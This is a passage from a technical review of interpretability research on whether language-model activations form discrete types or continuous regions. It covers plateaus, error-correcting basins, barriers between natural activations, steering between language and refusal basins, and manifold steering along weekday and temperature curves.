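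The straight curves are harder to interpret. Janiak and colleagues suggest that "mist" and "dust" share a region, but dividing by $d(1)$ hides how much the output changed in total. The two activations may simply be close together, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance.

The size of a region also depends on how much change in the output one tolerates. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student thesis proposal, defines the plateau around an activation as the connected set of points whose outputs stay within a distance $r$ of the original output. Every continuous network has such plateaus, even with random weights, and a larger $r$ makes them larger. The steepness of a boundary is therefore better evidence for types than the size or number of the regions.

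### How small bends add up

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) recorded the activations at each layer after the change to find where plateaus come from. According to Nonaka's summary of their results, plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the change and the recording, and in GPT-2 the MLPs contribute more to them than attention does.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the position between two categories, from 0 to 1, and suppose every layer changes it to

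$$g(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

This function is smooth and its slope never exceeds 1.5, so no single layer has a sharp boundary. But each layer moves points below 0.5 a little towards 0 and points above 0.5 a little towards 1.

| Starting position | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
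| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.998 |

After six layers, almost all of the change occurs in the middle fifth of the original path. Each half of the path is a basin, a region whose points later layers move closer together without ever making them identical. The same quantity would look continuous if measured across one layer and nearly discrete if measured across six.

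### Activations assembled from latents

If an activation were just a list of types, swapping some types for others would still give a normal activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* using plateaus, which are regions around an activation where small changes to it barely affect the model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier found plateaus around GPT-2's real activations but not around random points with the same mean and covariance, so mean and covariance alone don't explain them.

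Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations for the input to GPT-2 small's second layer. In a simple version, they replaced each active latent with another that is active about equally often, and gave it the same strength. In a structured version, they also tried to preserve the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others. They then moved each activation towards a random point until the final layer's activation had changed by a fixed distance.

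Real activations could move the furthest before the model's output changed substantially. Structured synthetic activations could move about as far as the random points, and simple ones moved the least. Giglemiani and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions of real activations also have plateaus, so reconstruction error does not explain the difference. The synthetic activations seem to lack the combination of latents that the model itself would produce.

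That is good evidence against treating an activation as an arbitrary bag of latents, but weak evidence against types. Types also come with rules about which ones can occur together. For example, a word can't be both a plural noun and a past-tense verb in the same use. So a model with perfectly discrete types might well have plateaus only around permitted combinations. The study also covers only one layer of one small model, using ten-token prompts.

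The curves rose at a steady rate before the steep part, so small differences do reach the final layer. KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, gave a stepped curve even for changes made right before the model computes its logits, so Giglemiani and colleagues relied on distances between activations instead.

They also describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic on individual latents. Removing a latent's contribution affected the model much more than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same distance. Weakening the latent affected the output almost as much as removing it. This would happen if the output depended on whether the feature exceeded a threshold not far below its usual strength. However, doubling would also have less effect than removal if the model's response levelled off gradually, so only the weakening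 result suggests a threshold.

### Whether some directions are special

Plateaus could occur without being specific to particular features if later layers responded little to small changes of any kind. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared single directions with mixtures of two. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards each direction until the response near the end of the model reached a threshold, which they set for each pair of directions.

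Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of change along the two directions, each measured in units of the amount that reaches the threshold by itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the boundary of the plateau with

$$|u|^p + |v|^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the boundary is a circle in these units, so mixtures work as well as the original directions. If $p$ is larger, the boundary bulges outwards, and an even mixture has to go further to reach it. Superposition requires $p > 2$, because a response with $p = 2$ can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions.

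In Gemma 2 9B, the average was 2.42 for directions between sets of prompts that contrasted in features such as gender, verb tense, natural language and programming language. It was 2.28 for the decoder directions of very active SAE latents, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control, including differences between random activations. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models.

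Mixing two latents changes the distance to the boundary, which would not be expected if latents were arbitrary cuts through a uniform region. At least some common latents therefore follow directions that the model treats specially. But the effect is small, because an even mixture reaches the boundary at $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the length for a single direction, which is only about 5% further when $p = 2.3$, the median for the contrasting prompts. The true effect may be larger, because imprecise directions lower $p$. In a toy model with known features, $p$ fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

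A model could be especially sensitive to a graded quantity such as sentiment, so a special direction need not belong to a type. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that the later layers may push activations back onto a curved surface after a disturbance, an explanation that involves no fixed feature directions.

### Barriers between natural activations

The most detailed map of these plateaus comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. Instead of a straight line, they moved along a circle around the origin that passes through an activation $x$:

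$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1, and $u$ is a perpendicular direction of length 1. Every point on the circle has the same length, unlike points on a straight path, which get shorter toward the middle. The experiment passed the circle through several layers and measured its speed, meaning how far the output moves for a small change in $\theta$. Low speed means the layers draw nearby points together, and high speed means the layers push them apart.

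When the circle passed through two activations from real text, each lay in its own slow stretch, with a fast stretch between them that Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier. Two synthetic activations usually shared one slow stretch with no barrier. The table gives the AUROC for separating real pairs from synthetic ones by barrier height. Gaussian activations have the mean and covariance of real activations, and shuffled activations combine individual numbers from different real ones.

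| Model | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

This is stronger evidence for learned boundaries than a stepped curve alone, because anything that bends every path through a transformer would also affect the synthetic pairs. Over a single layer, the speeds around natural and synthetic activations did not differ significantly, which is consistent with boundaries building up over several layers.

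Vector lengths give some evidence that the model corrects synthetic activations. Natural activations usually grow moderately from layer to layer, while synthetic ones with similar statistics often shrink. After more layers, the synthetic ones grow at nearly the natural rate, as if the model had moved them closer to natural activations.

In some experiments, including the main measurements of length, Finlayson and colleagues removed the context, leaving only the token and a beginning-of-text marker. The measured lengths were similar when they kept the context. But a basin found without context can reflect only the token and whatever earlier layers added to its activation. The test therefore suits a token like "Tuesday" better than a string variable, whose type the model has to get from earlier code.

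### Steering from one basin to another

Basins for single tokens wouldn't amount to types, but Finlayson and colleagues also found broader basins. They used Llama 3.1 8B's average activations on Wikipedia articles to compute one direction from English to Chinese and another from English to Greek. In the plane of these two directions, the space around each activation they show divides into three basins, one for each language, and the activation lies in the basin for its own language. The English basin is the largest.

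The basins also match the model's output. As activations moved along the line from English to Chinese, with the context removed, the most likely next token switched script between one basin and the other. Taking only the most likely token always produces abrupt changes, so the better evidence is that these changes occur near the barriers, which were measured separately.

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, the best strength should land it at the slowest point there. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing a strength separately for each token. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama's most likely next token was in Chinese script or in another script. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, fit any language. "Best possible" refers to the ideal strength for each token, chosen by looking at the results.

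| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other script, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Other script, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Chosen by basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Choosing by basin beat the tuned fixed strength on both kinds of text. For Chinese tokens, it closed about 9% of the gap to the best possible result on Wikipedia and about 41% on other web text. The 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens that the paper highlights comes from the other web text, where the rate fell from 8.2% to 6.6%.

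The gain shows that the speed measurements contain useful information about the model's behaviour, but not that the basins are necessary for the gain. Even in a smooth space, some English activations would start closer to the Chinese ones than others, so setting the steering strength separately for each token should work better than using a fixed strength. A fairer comparison would move every activation to the same final position along the English–Chinese direction, without using basins. Shafran and colleagues' steering towards region centres is similar, but it also changes the activation in other directions.

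Refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct is a more dramatic example. Activations from an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one basin along a refusal direction, and those from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in another. Moving only the first token's activation in the harmless answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations of the following tokens tended to lie in that basin too.

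The result suggests two distinct modes of response, but a written answer can also be all-or-nothing because a model that has written the first words of a refusal is very likely to continue it. A small, gradual change in the probability of the first word can therefore change the whole answer. One could test this explanation by tracking the logits at the first token while moving from one basin to the other.

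### Gradual change along a curve

Experiments on weekdays and temperatures seem to contradict this, because the output changes smoothly as activations move along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a curve through the averages, and moved the activations along it in 50 steps. The model's probabilities shifted steadily from one day to the next. When the activations instead followed a straight line between distant days, the probabilities jumped from one to the other, skipping the days in between.

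Outputs along the smooth paths also stayed closer to those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues measured a deviation of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and they found the same pattern for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for curves that represent the mean of a probability distribution. A straight path between two unrelated prompts may also leave the region of activations that the model normally produces, which could explain part of the jump that Janiak and colleagues saw.

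Several differences between the experiments might explain the contrast:

| Experiment | Layers | Path | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | From the first layer to the last | Straight line between prompts | Distance between activations | Often abrupt |
| Finlayson and colleagues, Llama | 16 to 19 | Circle through two activations | Speed | Barrier |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | From 28 to the output | Curve through averages for neighbouring answers | Probabilities | Gradual |
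| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | From 19 to the output | Short steps between neighbouring averages | Probabilities | Gradual |

Llama has 32 layers, so a change at layer 28 leaves few layers for a boundary to build up. That can't fully explain why the outputs change smoothly, because Finlayson and colleagues saw barriers after only a few layers. Measuring probabilities can't explain the smoothness either, because converting logits to probabilities tends to make a gradual change look abrupt.

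Averaging could explain some of the gradual change that Wurgaft and colleagues report, because their results are averages over 16 prompts. If the output for each prompt switched suddenly, but at a different point between Monday and Tuesday, the average would still change gradually. The temperature experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* is better evidence that later layers can use a quantity in a graded way, because it started from a single prompt near the middle of the range, which rules out averaging over prompts, and many layers remained after layer 19.

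The most likely explanation is that the paths run in different kinds of direction. Suppose the later layers shrink any disturbance that takes an activation off the temperature curve but preserve movement along the curve. The model would then correct errors and still distinguish 20 degrees from 21. For days of the week, the later layers might also pull activations weakly toward a separate point for each day, so that changing the hour has some effect within a day and more effect near midnight.

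The space is continuous in both cases, but only the weekdays have anything like types, and these would exist in how the model reads the space, not in how it stores the information. One could test this by perturbing the same activation along its curve and away from it, then comparing how much of each perturbation persists. None of these studies makes that comparison for weekdays.

### Whether the boundaries follow categories or words

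A boundary is evidence for a type such as "plural noun" only if it separates plural nouns from other words, rather than just one word from another. Most evidence for sharp boundaries doesn't show this. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between almost any two natural activations, but these usually come from different tokens. Without a control such as the path from "dog" to "cat", which are both singular nouns, the barriers may only separate individual words.

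Janiak and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The pairs with nearly straight curves consistently ended in the same token, often "the" or a comma, even when the rest of the text was unrelated. The pairs with very steep curves ended in different tokens, and in most of the printed examples one of the two was a line break. This looks more like a link between regions and tokens, although they interpret it as a link between regions and meaning. The first layer is also unlikely to reveal a link to anything other than tokens. An activation there still consists largely of the token itself, and the experiment leaves the rest of prompt A in place, so swapping one "the" for another changes very little.

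The language basins are the best counterexample, because each covers many words. Narrow basins for words and broad ones for languages can coexist because they appear along different directions. Grammatical number could also have a broad basin, but none of these studies tested for one.

Pairs with the same token in different contexts would make a much cleaner test, because a boundary between them could not be a boundary between words. Finlayson and colleagues expect such activations to behave differently from the ones they studied, and suggest that these may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. For data types, the test could use the pairs of programs that differ only in the assignment to `x`, at a layer where the model has already carried the type information to the later token being compared. If the model treats data types as discrete, the path from an integer `x` to a string `x` should cross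 a barrier, while a path between two programs with different integers should not.
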